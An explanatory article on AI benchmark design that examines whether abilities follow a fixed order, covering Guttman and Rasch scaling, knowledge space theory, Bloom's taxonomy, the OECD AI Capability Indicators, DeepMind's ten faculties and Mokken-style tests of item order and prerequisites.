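# How to design and score AI benchmarks when abilities do not appear in a fixed order

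## What a benchmark assumes about the order of abilities

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside testers run a system on the tasks and treat the resulting number as a measure of some ability, such as mathematical reasoning or programming. Each separately scored question or task is an *item*, and the ability the items are meant to measure is the *construct*. Testers cannot observe the construct directly, so they infer it from the answers, as a teacher infers from a pupil's answers whether the pupil understands fractions.

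GSM8K is a well-known benchmark for language models (AI systems that read and write text). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses GSM8K as its example. The benchmark is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, which is its *construct*. The items are grade-school word problems, and an answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly. The benchmark's *construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of mathematical reasoning.

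A benchmark score is usually the share of items passed. Some benchmarks report a *level* instead. The designer sorts the items into groups ranked from simple to complex and assigns each system a level. Either way, one number summarizes perhaps a thousand passes and failures. How much a reader can infer about those individual results from the number depends on whether systems master abilities in a fixed order.

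### The Guttman scale

The strictest version of a fixed order is the Guttman scale, which Louis Guttman developed in the 1940s for questionnaire data. Anyone who passes an item on this scale also passes every easier one, so the total score is enough to work out which items a person passed. *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (He, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with arithmetic skills in order: counting, addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A pupil who scores 3 can count, add and subtract, but cannot yet multiply or divide.

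Guttman pictured this as a chart with people as rows and answers as columns, as described in *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998), a note that reprints passages from his 1944 paper. The chart now usually has one column per item. When people are sorted by score and items by difficulty, a single quantity can reproduce every answer in the data if, and only if, the passes form a triangle.

Suppose a small benchmark has four items, listed here from easiest to hardest for people:

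- A: count the objects in a photograph
- B: add two three-digit numbers
- C: solve a school word problem
- D: prove a lemma from a research paper

Each pattern of results lists 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, in the order ABCD. Only five of the 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patterns fit the scale.

| Score | Possible patterns | Pattern that fits the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 1 | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | 1000 |
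| 2 | 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101, 0011 | 1100 |
| 3 | 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 | 1110 |
| 4 | 1111 | 1111 |

If the scale holds, a score of 2 means that the system can count and add. Otherwise, the system could have passed any of six pairs of items. One system might have passed counting and addition (1100) and another the word problem and the proof (0011), giving them the same score with no successes in common. A test with *n* items allows 2ⁿ patterns, of which *n* + 1 fit the scale, so only 11 of the 1,024 patterns on a ten-item test fit.

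Real test-takers slip and guess, so hardly any data set fits perfectly. He, Rubinstein and colleagues (2016), in *TopicResponse*, call the Guttman scale overly idealised and turn to its probabilistic counterpart, the Rasch model. This is the simplest model in item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that predict a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. With ability θ and item difficulty β,

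P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a pass is one half. Easier items are likelier passes, but never certain ones.

Under this looser model, even where a single order exists, a total score shows which abilities a system has only if the items are well apart in difficulty. If the four items have difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2, about 80% of systems that score 2 will have passed exactly A and B, whatever their ability. If the difficulties are −0.5, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the figure drops to about 32%.

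Benchmark users commonly summarise a system by its mean score. In doing so, they rely on this model more than they may realise. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the total score contains all the information the answers give about ability, and answers to different items are independent once ability is fixed, then there is a single underlying ability and the Rasch model must hold. Anyone who treats the average as a complete summary is therefore assuming that the items have the same order of difficulty for every system.

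A benchmark designer can knowingly assume a fixed order of abilities as a simplification. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, places models and whole benchmarks on one numerical scale. The paper acknowledges that a single number does not cleanly capture a model's capabilities, but uses one because it is simple and the results agree with expert assessments. Those are fair reasons to rank models this way, but they do not justify inferring from a model's position which tasks it can do.

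### Three claims about order

Somebody who reads "level 3" as "can do everything up to level 3, as a person at that level could" is relying on three separate claims:

- *Shared order*: AI systems find the same items hard, so one difficulty order (a ranking of items by how often test-takers pass them) fits all of them.
- *Human order*: that ranking matches the ranking for people.
- *Prerequisites*: the lower abilities are ones without which a system could not exercise the higher ones.

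Each can be true while the next is false. Take three systems, P, Q and R, and the four items above.

| Case | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared order, different from the human one | 0100 | 0110 | 0111 |
| Human order, no prerequisite | 1000 | 1100 | 1110 |

In the top row, the systems fit a perfect Guttman scale, but its order is B, C, D, A. Item A, counting objects in a photograph, is the easiest for people and the only one that all three systems fail. A designer who checked only whether AI systems agree with each other would find nothing wrong, and a reader who assumed that R could count would be mistaken.

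In the bottom row, everything matches the human order. If we switch off R's image input, R fails the counting item but solves the word problem exactly as before, because it never used vision for that. Solving the word problem therefore did not depend on counting, even though counting came earlier.

Prerequisites do not guarantee a shared order either. Suppose no system can solve the word problem without knowing how to add, and counting objects in photographs is independent of both. One system passes only the counting item (1000), and another passes addition and the word problem (0110). Both results are consistent with the prerequisite, but no single ranking of the items fits both.

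### How closely the AI order follows the human one

Doubts about the human order go back to robotics. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that engineers could fairly easily get computers to match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but might never get them to see and move about as well as a one-year-old child. This is Moravec's paradox. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists "easy things are easy and hard things are hard" among the fallacies of AI research. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at marking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

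A few striking pairs prove little, however. In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that nobody had ever tested the paradox. He argued that researchers discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, but ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as picking hit songs. Leaving out those two groups makes human and machine difficulty look opposed, whether or not they are.

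Researchers have compared the two orders item by item within particular tests. Most report a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

The largest comparison suggests that language models share an order of difficulty that differs from the human one. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the published results of thousands of language models on six datasets to estimate each item's difficulty with the Rasch model, then divided each dataset into ten bins from easy to hard. They then tested models from the Qwen3 family, whose results had not been used in the estimates. Accuracy fell steadily from the easy bins to the hard ones, so the order held for new models, at least when items were grouped into ten bins. The estimated difficulties mostly had little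 or no positive correlation with human measures such as school grade and expert ratings. The number of reasoning steps in a problem correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K and at −0.08 on MATH, another mathematics benchmark.

Those human measures are labels and proxies, though; a fourth-grade question is not always easier than a fifth-grade one. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used difficulties measured on real students, including medical licensing questions each answered by more than 300 students, and asked over 20 models to predict how hard each item would be. The predictions correlated with the students' results at 0.28 on average, from 0.13 for the medical questions to 0.41 for SAT mathematics. The models' predictions resembled one another more than they resembled the student data, but this is limited evidence that the models share an order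 of difficulty, since models can make the same predictions and still fail different items. The more relevant result for benchmark design is that difficulty estimated from the items the models got wrong matched the student results even less well.

Word puzzles show a similar pattern. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared models with 10,000 human solvers per puzzle on the New York Times Spelling Bee, where players build words from seven letters. Correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. Yet the models missed "data", "loll" and "acai" 94% to 98% of the time, while 83% to 91% of the solvers, who could use hints, found them. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, model accuracy generally rose with the number of correct human judgments on an item. GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless solved 72.5%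 of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong, and the researchers found no single cause when they reviewed those items by hand.

Within these tests, the human order is a loose guide, whereas a literal reading of Moravec would suggest that it is reversed. A correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 leaves far too many exceptions to infer one particular pass from another.

### Three meanings of "lower-level"

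Part of the confusion comes from the word "lower". An ability may be called lower-level because adults find it easier, because children acquire it earlier, or because it is part of a larger ability. A designer who mixes up these meanings will use evidence for one to support another.

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes core knowledge as at once effortless for humans, present from early childhood and the basis of advanced reasoning. Its benchmark, CoreCognition, tests 12 such abilities in models that handle images as well as text, and arranges them by the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of child development. Adults scored about 76% on spatiality, which belongs to the infant stage, and about 92% on tool use, which belongs to the last stage. The spatial questions may just have been awkwardly worded, but on these items the ability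 that appears earlier in childhood was not easier for adults.

The evidence is mixed on whether the early abilities are components of the later ones. Across 230 models, scores on several infant-stage abilities correlated only weakly with scores on most later-stage ones, and Li, Gao and colleagues conclude that the models lack the scaffolding that children have. But they also report that most of the 12 abilities strongly predict performance on other, higher-level benchmarks. Neither kind of correlation can settle the question, because if nearly every model had a prerequisite ability, scores on it would barely vary and so would correlate with nothing. Two abilities can also improve together in bigger models without either depending on the other.

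A deeper difficulty is that the components of a skill depend on the method used. Multiplying long numbers on paper involves adding columns of digits, but typing them into a calculator does not. A designer's list of components normally describes how a person would perform the skill, and an AI system may use a different method.

### What a pass proves, and what part of a skill is worth

The first of two practical problems is deciding what passing a high level shows about the levels below. A designer can place a system by the highest item it passes, the number of items it passes before its first failure, or the total number it passes. These rules give the same level for the five patterns that fit a Guttman scale, but three different levels for each of the other eleven. For example, a system with the pattern 1011 (it counts, fails to add, and passes the rest) is placed at levels 4, 1 and 3 by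 the three rules respectively.

An *order reversal* occurs when a system passes a task classed as higher but fails one classed as lower. Such reversals are common enough that Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) take them as their starting point in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*. The benchmark designer has to decide whether a reversal is real, and then whether failing the lower task should count against passing the higher one.

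The other problem is how to credit a system that has only part of a skill. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed define what they measure as a composite of abilities. Yet 40.7% score by exact match alone, and only 0.9% rely solely on a metric that allows partial credit.

A benchmark task might be to buy a plane ticket in four steps: find the flights, compare the prices, fill in the form and pay. If only a completed task earns credit, a system that does everything except pay gets zero, the same as a system that does nothing. Awarding a quarter of a point per step separates the two, but a score of 0.75 doesn't show which step is missing. A system that skips the price comparison still buys a ticket, though it may cost more than necessary, while a system that can't pay doesn't get one. Whether the second system deserves 0.75 depends on whether the benchmark is supposed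 to measure how many steps a system can do or whether it can buy a ticket.

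## Choosing a capability taxonomy and stating what its levels claim

A designer needs a list of abilities and an account of how they relate before deciding how much credit to give for completing three steps out of four. A *capability taxonomy* sorts abilities into categories or levels. Designers often borrow one from psychology or education and start writing items right away. But anyone who arranges abilities in levels makes a claim about AI systems, and that claim may be false.

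### Four ways to arrange the same skills

Suppose a benchmark for travel assistants covers four skills:

- a: search for flights
- b: pick out the cheapest suitable flight
- c: fill in a web form
- d: book the cheapest suitable flight without help

A *flat list* names the four skills without specifying how they relate. A system could have any of the 16 possible combinations, so the designer must test each skill separately.

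A *ladder* ranks the four abilities a, b, c, d, as on a Guttman scale. A system can then have only five possible sets of abilities, from none to all four, and a system at level 3 has a, b and c. Filling in a form does not depend on comparing prices, but the designer of a ladder still has to put c somewhere, and every position implies a relation between abilities that nobody has a reason to believe in.

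A *partial order* includes only the relations the designer believes hold. A system cannot pick the cheapest flight without a list of flights, so b needs a. Booking that flight needs both b and c. Nothing connects c with a or b, so the designer does not rank c against either.

With *overlapping categories*, one item can belong to several groups. The designer might file the booking task under "web use", "arithmetic" and "planning". This accurately describes what the task draws on, but makes failures harder to interpret because a failed booking could reflect a weakness in any of the three.

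Designers can also mix these forms. A common mix is a flat list of subjects with a ladder of levels inside each, as school reports often have.

### Knowledge space theory

Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne worked out the mathematics of prerequisites in testing in *Spaces for the Assessment of Knowledge* (1985), the founding paper of knowledge space theory. They describe a test-taker by a *knowledge state*, the set of problems that person can solve, instead of the number most tests use. Prerequisites rule out some states. In the travel benchmark, no system can have b without a, or d without both b and c, which leaves seven of the 16 states.

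| Number of skills | States the prerequisites allow |
|---|---|
| 0 | none of the skills |
| 1 | {a}, {c} |
| 2 | {a, b}, {a, c} |
| 3 | {a, b, c} |
| 4 | {a, b, c, d} |

In all seven states, a system that can do d can do everything else, and a system that cannot do a cannot do b or d either. Success at c shows nothing about a or b. A total of 0, 3 or 4 identifies the state exactly, but a system with a total of 2 can search and either compare prices or fill in forms, and the total doesn't show which. Anyone who adopts a partial order therefore has to report the state itself, because the total loses information the order was meant to preserve.

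A partial order can also save some testing. If testers start with b and the system passes, they can infer that it has ability a and need only test c and, if it passes that, d. If it fails b, they can rule out d and test only a and c. Either way, they need at most three tests, provided the results are reliable.

Doignon and Falmagne's central condition is that if two states are possible, so is the state that combines them. For example, if one person can do only a and b, and another can do only c, then {a, b, c} is also a possible state. Simple prerequisites also imply a second condition, that whatever two possible states have in common is also a possible state. Doignon and Falmagne dropped this second condition for a reason that matters for AI.

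A system might multiply long numbers by adding columns of digits or by using a calculator, so {column addition, multiplication} and {calculator, multiplication} are both possible states. Their intersection, {multiplication}, is impossible because the system needs one method or the other. No list of rules of the form "x needs y" can allow the first two states and exclude the third, so the designer has to write "multiplication needs column addition or a calculator". Writing only "multiplication needs column addition" would rule out {calculator, multiplication}, and the designer would then have to treat a valid result as an anomaly.

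The theory derives the possible states from prerequisites that someone has to supply, and an expert will tend to list the steps a person would take.

### Bloom's taxonomy and half a century of students

The best-known hierarchy in education comes from *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (1956), edited by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom. It has six classes, from simple to complex: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Teachers use them to check that an exam tests more than recall. Bloom's group also hypothesized something stronger, that the classes are cumulative, meaning that work at each one uses the classes below it. They had seen more students do well on simple questions and badly on complex ones than the reverse, but admitted that this evidence was incomplete.

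George Madaus, Elinor Woods and Ronald Nuttall tested whether the ladder is cumulative in *A Causal Model Analysis of Bloom's Taxonomy* (1973). They used path analysis, a method that splits the correlations among several scores into direct links and links that run through another score. In a cumulative ladder, each class should depend directly only on the one just below it. The three lowest classes, up to application, roughly formed such a chain, but the structure branched above them. Much of the connection among the higher classes disappeared when they added a measure of students' general ability. Students who did well on one kind of complex question tended to do well on another largely because of that general ability.

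G. M. Seddon's 1978 review, *The Properties of Bloom's Taxonomy of Educational Objectives for the Cognitive Domain*, examined whether people agree about which class a question belongs to and whether the classes form a hierarchy. Seddon concluded that research had not shown whether the hierarchy exists.

That is little to show for more than twenty years of work, partly because a question's category depends on who is answering it. A student who has never seen a proof has to synthesize it, while one who has seen it can recall it. Bloom's group knew this and told examiners to take students' earlier schooling into account. That is harder to do for AI systems, because the developer may not disclose what the system saw in training.

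Lorin Anderson, David Krathwohl and others revised Bloom's taxonomy in 2001. They renamed the classes (remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate, create), swapped the top two, and let the classes overlap. They still held that the classes run broadly from simple to complex, but no longer required a strict hierarchy. A benchmark designer who cites Bloom to support a strict hierarchy is relying on a claim that the revisers relaxed and that research on students never established.

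AI benchmarks have inherited this ambiguity. In *EduEval*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combined Bloom's classes with Webb's Depth of Knowledge, a scheme that grades school tasks by how much thinking they demand. They sorted about 11,000 questions, most from Chinese schools, into six levels: memory, understanding, application, reasoning, creativity and ethics. They criticise Bloom for assuming a rigid progression and say their own taxonomy implies no linear progression of abilities. Yet they also call the levels hierarchical and say that higher-level tasks build on foundational abilities.

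It is hard to tell whether a model's success at creativity is evidence about its memory, or whether ethics, the top level, requires creativity. Performance also varies within levels. In application, the top-ranked model answered 95.4% of primary-school problems correctly but classified only 27.8% of classroom dialogues correctly. Six named categories would have conveyed the same results without implying that some depend on others. If Ma and colleagues do believe that particular tasks depend on others, a list of those dependencies would be more useful than the word "hierarchical".

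### The OECD's nine ladders

In June 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators. These are nine scales, each with five levels, meant to show policy makers how AI compares with human abilities. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The method, set out in the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, drew on a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts, and another 25 researchers reviewed the result. The OECD also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out of the beta release.

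The ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024. They appear in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, along with the systems that justified them.

| Scale | Rating | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | language models such as GPT-4o |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | language models and related generative AI |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, which plays board games |
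| Vision | 3 | advanced vision systems |
| Problem solving | 2 | symbolic AI, for example for planning logistics |
| Social interaction | 2 | language models; social robots such as Sony's AIBO |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | language models and agents |
| Manipulation | 2 | robotic arms in controlled factory settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | delivery robots and industrial automation |

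The right-hand column shows how to read the ratings. They describe the field as a whole, and no single system had all nine. On creativity, for example, the field's rating of 3 comes from AlphaZero, while the OECD's experts considered language models typical of level 2. Two systems with the same rating can also have little in common. On social interaction, the language models reached level 2 through strong memory for earlier exchanges, although they had no body and limited social perception. AIBO, a robot dog, also reached level 2, with a body and basic perception but much weaker problem-solving.

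The chapter on method has a stricter rule for awarding a level than the overview chapter. According to the method chapter, AI at a given level can robustly and reliably reproduce "all aspects" of the capability up to that level, though any specific system may lack some of them. Under the overview's rule, a system need only consistently have most of the aspects described. If a level describes ten aspects, a reader may assume all ten under the first rule, but under the second the system might have only six, and the reader cannot tell which six.

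The language rating shows why this choice matters. The short description of level 3 includes advanced logical reasoning, but the commentary on the rating reports that language models could not do well-formed analytical reasoning, tended to invent facts and could not learn as they went along. The OECD's experts placed the models on the threshold between levels 2 and 3 and gave them a 3 because they had most of the other aspects of that level. That judgment is defensible, but a policy maker who read the short description would wrongly conclude that the models were capable of advanced logical reasoning.

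The OECD ranks the levels by difficulty for AI, with achievements already made at the lower levels and those still to come higher up. This is a claim that AI systems share an order, not that humans follow the same order or that lower levels are prerequisites for higher ones. The upper part of each scale is a forecast, but the lower part is largely a record of what the field did first, so it would be odd if current systems contradicted it.

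The OECD's experts made differing forecasts about related abilities. Hallucination, which is when language models state false information as fact, is expected to disappear at level 5 on the scale for knowledge, learning and memory. Critical thinking also appears only at level 5 on the language scale, but critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD acknowledges that these placements reflect different views of how hard the problem is and may need harmonising. Until they are harmonised, readers cannot compare level 3 on one scale with level 3 on another.

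The OECD acknowledges other weaknesses. Many levels have no formal test, especially in social interaction and creativity, so experts relied on their own judgment. Some capabilities overlap, and some scales compare AI with an average person while others compare it with an expert. Lower-level abilities that exist in narrow applications may be difficult to combine in one general system, which is a serious concern for any scale that readers might take as cumulative.

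The ratings are also old. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, but the project page for its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, which listed publications up to 26 May 2026, included no revision of the ratings. In July the OECD was still presenting the indicators as a beta version, with the first full version to follow. The published ratings therefore predate the agents released in 2025, which the OECD had left for the next edition. Meanwhile, *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares AI's capabilities on the nine scales with the requirements of occupations to estimate which jobs AI could affect most, so an error of one level could now change the estimate for an entire occupation.

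### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind proposed a taxonomy without levels in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, want to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they understand as AI with the full range of human cognitive capabilities. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
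- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite: a system exercises them by applying several basic faculties together.

Burnell and colleagues' framework is closest to a set of overlapping categories. They write that the eight basic faculties overlap and build on one another, and they describe the two composites as contexts in which faculties work together. This is a weaker claim than a partial order with the eight faculties below the two composites. Selective attention, for example, comes under attention, although psychologists often count it as an executive function. Learning and memory are so close that testers may struggle to separate them. The problem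 is learning if a system recalls old facts but cannot take in a correction, and memory if it takes in the correction but later loses it.

The framework also makes no assumption about how a system performs a task, which avoids one problem with human lists of prerequisites. Burnell and colleagues use "low-level" for vision that deals with surface features such as edges and colours, and "high-level" for vision that deals with meaning. Counting the objects in a picture is high-level on this definition, however easy adults find it. They add that in people one kind of processing can work without the other, so a low-level ability is not necessarily a prerequisite for a high-level one.

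The evaluation protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on many cognitive tasks for each faculty. The tasks should target specific abilities, stay private so that systems cannot train on them, vary in format and in difficulty for people, and undergo an independent audit.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education.
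3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms, and report the ten results as a profile.

The protocol requires tasks that isolate each faculty, and according to the theory, faculties overlap. Both are reasonable, but together they make test items hard to write. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. They still prefer to test whole systems, with their built-in tools, because people use whole systems.

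Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half may include different people each time. If the ten faculties were unrelated among people, only about one person in 1,024 would fall below the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still less than half.

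A designer who adopts the framework does commit to covering all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of them will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. They present this as a starting point and say researchers have yet to establish how each faculty relates to practical performance. They also found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they insist that a profile cannot replace tests of complete jobs. A designer can use the ten faculties without assuming any order, as long as nobody later treats the list as a sequence.

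### The case for a strict hierarchy

Without a fixed order of levels, an overall score can hide important differences between systems. Suppose two medical assistants are each scored from 0 to 1 on general reasoning, medical knowledge and dealing with patients. One scores 0.7 on all three, and the other scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. Both average 0.7, but a hospital should not treat them as equivalent, because the second assistant's weaker medical knowledge could lead it to recommend a wrong treatment, however clearly and kindly it explained it.

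Proponents of "hierarchical capability dependency" generalise from such cases. They argue that general abilities support professional ones, which in turn support good conduct towards users, so a weakness at one level limits every level above it. On this view, a tester who finds a failure at the top should look for its cause further down. The order of training seems to fit too, since language models gain broad knowledge mostly in the first stage, from huge quantities of text, and professional polish and manners later. If all this were right, developers could use a hierarchy to decide what to repair as well as to rank systems.

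The simplest formula in this spirit replaces the average with the minimum:

overall ability = min(C₁, C₂, C₃),

where each C is the score at one level. The first assistant keeps its 0.7 and the second drops to 0.4, which matches the hospital's intuition.

However, the minimum contains no hierarchy. Swap the levels around in any way and the result stays the same. The formula treats all three abilities as necessary for the job, which may well be true of medicine, and is silent on whether one supports another. To express a hierarchy, the designer would have to cap each level by the one below it:

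S₁ = C₁, and Sₖ = min(Cₖ, Sₖ₋₁) for every higher level.

The second assistant's scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 now become 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The formula has overwritten the 0.8 it earned for dealing well with patients. This is the worst feature of building a hierarchy into the scoring. An assistant that is good with patients but bad at medicine could show that the hierarchy is wrong, but the rule removes that evidence, so the final scores can never count against the hierarchy.

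Both formulas also treat a score of 0.4 in medical knowledge as equally bad as 0.4 in dealing with patients. But these scores are percentages on different tests, and a designer could raise either by writing easier items. Neither formula allows for another way to do the job, such as an assistant that knows little medicine but looks everything up.

Correlations between levels are weak evidence that one ability depends on another. Models that fail at school mathematics may also fail at diagnosis because they are weak overall, much as general ability accounted for links between Bloom's classes. A low correlation between two levels is also weak evidence of a bottleneck, since unrelated abilities would produce one too. The order of training is an unreliable guide to which abilities depend on others, because developers now teach models a good deal of reasoning in the later stages.

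Supporters of a strict hierarchy are right that strength in one ability often cannot make up for weakness in another. A designer can state this about a particular job, and score the job accordingly, without claiming that abilities in general form a strict hierarchy.

### What to write down before making items

Once results arrive, it is tempting to move an awkward item to another level and keep the theory. A designer who has written down the claims beforehand will find this harder to do. For the travel benchmark, the document could be as short as this:

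1. The four skills form a partial order in which b needs a, and d needs b and c. The benchmark makes no claim about whether c is easier or harder than a or b.
2. Skill b needs a because a system must have a list of flights to choose from. A system that receives the list from the user or from another program can do b without a, and testers will record when this happens.
3. "Higher" means "needs the others". It does not mean that people find the skill harder or learn it later.
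4. A system has a skill if it passes at least 18 of 20 items. (A system that gets 80% of such items right would still reach 18 about one time in five, so the designer may want more items.)
5. Each result belongs to one version of one system, with a stated set of tools, on a stated date. Testers will not combine the best results of several systems.
6. The human comparison group consists of adults who have booked a flight online before, working with the same websites and the same time limit.
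7. Items for b also require arithmetic, and items for every skill require reading. The designer will list these requirements item by item.
8. If systems often pass d and fail a, and the items turn out to be sound, the designer will remove the prerequisite and leave the scores as they are.

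## Testing whether the levels form an order

Once a designer has written down which abilities should come first, test results can show whether the claim holds. The data form a table with one row per model and one column per item, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The designer then works through five steps:

1. For each pair of items, count the models that pass the harder one and fail the easier one, and compare the count with chance.
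2. Compare the items' ranking by pass rate with the intended ranking.
3. Repeat the comparison separately for weaker and stronger models.
4. Test each claimed prerequisite on the models that lack the lower ability.
5. Read the items that do not fit before changing or deleting anything.

### Counting Guttman errors

Suppose 100 models attempt two items from the travel benchmark. In item a, the model has to find the flights from Oslo to Rome on a certain day. In item b, it has to look up that day's flights itself and work out which of four airlines has the cheapest suitable one.

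| | Pass b | Fail b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Fail a | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A *Guttman error* occurs when a model passes the harder item of a pair and fails the easier one. Fewer models passed b, so b is the harder item, and the table contains ten errors. To tell whether ten is a lot, the designer needs to know how many would occur by chance. A quarter of the models failed a and 60% passed b. If the two results were unrelated, 100 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 15 models would make the error. The psychologist Jane Loevinger's coefficient H compares the two numbers:

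H = 1 − observed errors / expected errors = 1 − 10/15 = 0.33.

H is 1 if there are no errors and 0 if there are as many as chance predicts. *Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses* (Stochl, Jones and Croudace, 2012) defines it as the covariance of the two items divided by the largest covariance their pass rates allow. This gives the same answer, 0.05/0.15. For a longer test, the designer adds up the observed and expected errors separately over all pairs of items, divides the observed total by the expected total, and subtracts the result from 1.

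Robert Mokken built a method of scale analysis on this coefficient and proposed a rule of thumb for reading it. Items do not form a usable scale if the coefficient is below 0.3. The scale is weak from 0.3 to 0.4, moderate from 0.4 to 0.5, and strong from 0.5 upward. The two travel items therefore form a weak scale. These thresholds are conventions from questionnaire research and were not set for AI benchmarks. The free software package "mokken" does the calculations, and *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis* (Sijtsma and van der Ark, 2017) covers the common misunderstandings.

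### The intended order needs its own test

H is calculated using the order of the items in the data, not the designer's opinion of their order. *The Attitudes to Ageing Questionnaire*, which applies Mokken scaling to a psychological questionnaire, explains that the harder item is the one with the lower average score.

Suppose the designer put item a at level 1 and item b at level 2, and 40 models passed both, 40 passed only b, 20 passed neither and none passed only a. Item a is then the harder item, every model that passed a also passed b, and H is 1. But all 40 models that passed just one item contradict the designer's order. This is the shared but non-human order described earlier, and a designer who looked only at H would miss it.

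The models that passed exactly one of the two items provide a test of the intended order. Of the 35 such models in the first table, 25 passed only a and 10 passed only b. If the items were equally hard, each of these models would be equally likely to have passed either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. So the data support placing a below b, even though H is weak.

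H also depends on which models the designer tests. Suppose 50 models pass both items and 50 fail both. About 25 errors would be expected by chance and none occur, so H is 1, even though the items are equally hard and have no order. Now suppose all 100 models have the same ability, and each has a 90% chance of passing a and a 30% chance of passing b. About three errors occur, which is the number expected by chance, so H is close to 0 even though every model finds b harder. H rises with the spread of ability among the tested models, so the designer should test models from the range of ability in which people will use the levels.

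A ranking that holds on average can also fail for some models. Here are two items given to 200 models. The models are split into a weaker and a stronger half by their scores on the rest of the benchmark.

| | Weaker 100 | Stronger 100 | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass item 1 | 40 | 85 | 125 |
| Pass item 2 | 5 | 100 | 105 |

Item 2 is harder overall. If passes on the two items are unrelated within each half, there are 18 errors against an expected 39, so H is 0.54, which counts as strong. But item 2 is easier than item 1 for the stronger half of the models, so placing it at the higher level would be right only for the weaker half.

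Stochl and colleagues treat this as a separate assumption, invariant item ordering, which requires the items to have the same order of difficulty at every level of ability. A designer can check it by swapping the rows and columns of the table and calculating H again. The new coefficient, Hᵀ, is based on how often the stronger of two models fails an item that the weaker one passes. Values below 0.3 mean that the item order is too inaccurate to be useful. Comparing pass rates in a few ability groups, as in the table above, is cruder but shows which items change places.

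### Testing a prerequisite

The travel designer claimed that b *needs* a, which is a stronger claim than an order of difficulty. In the first table, 25 models failed a, and 10 of these (40%) passed b. H compares that 40% with the 60% pass rate on b among all models (1 − 0.40/0.60 = 0.33), so an H of 0.33 shows only that models that fail a do worse on b than models in general. If b needs a, models that fail a should pass b no more often than they would by guessing.

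With four airlines to choose from, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If 25 models only guessed, about six would pass on average, and ten or more would pass about 7% of the time. The results cast some doubt on the prerequisite but do not refute it. If item b had asked for the airline's name and the price without giving options, guessing would almost never have worked, and ten passes would have been strong evidence against the prerequisite.

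A high H does not establish a prerequisite. If b required a and every model that failed a guessed on b, the same arithmetic would give H = 1 − 0.25/0.60 = 0.58. Two abilities that only tend to improve together could also produce that value.

Careless mistakes on the lower item complicate the comparison. Suppose models that can search still fail item a 5% of the time. Then about four of the 25 models that failed item a did so carelessly, and those four would pass item b at the usual rate of two in three. Adding the other 21 models' correct guesses gives about eight expected passes, so ten would not be surprising. Designers can reduce this problem by using many items to test the lower ability. A model that can search but makes careless mistakes 5% of the time will almost never fail ten of 20 search items, so a designer can safely treat a model that fails that many as lacking the ability.

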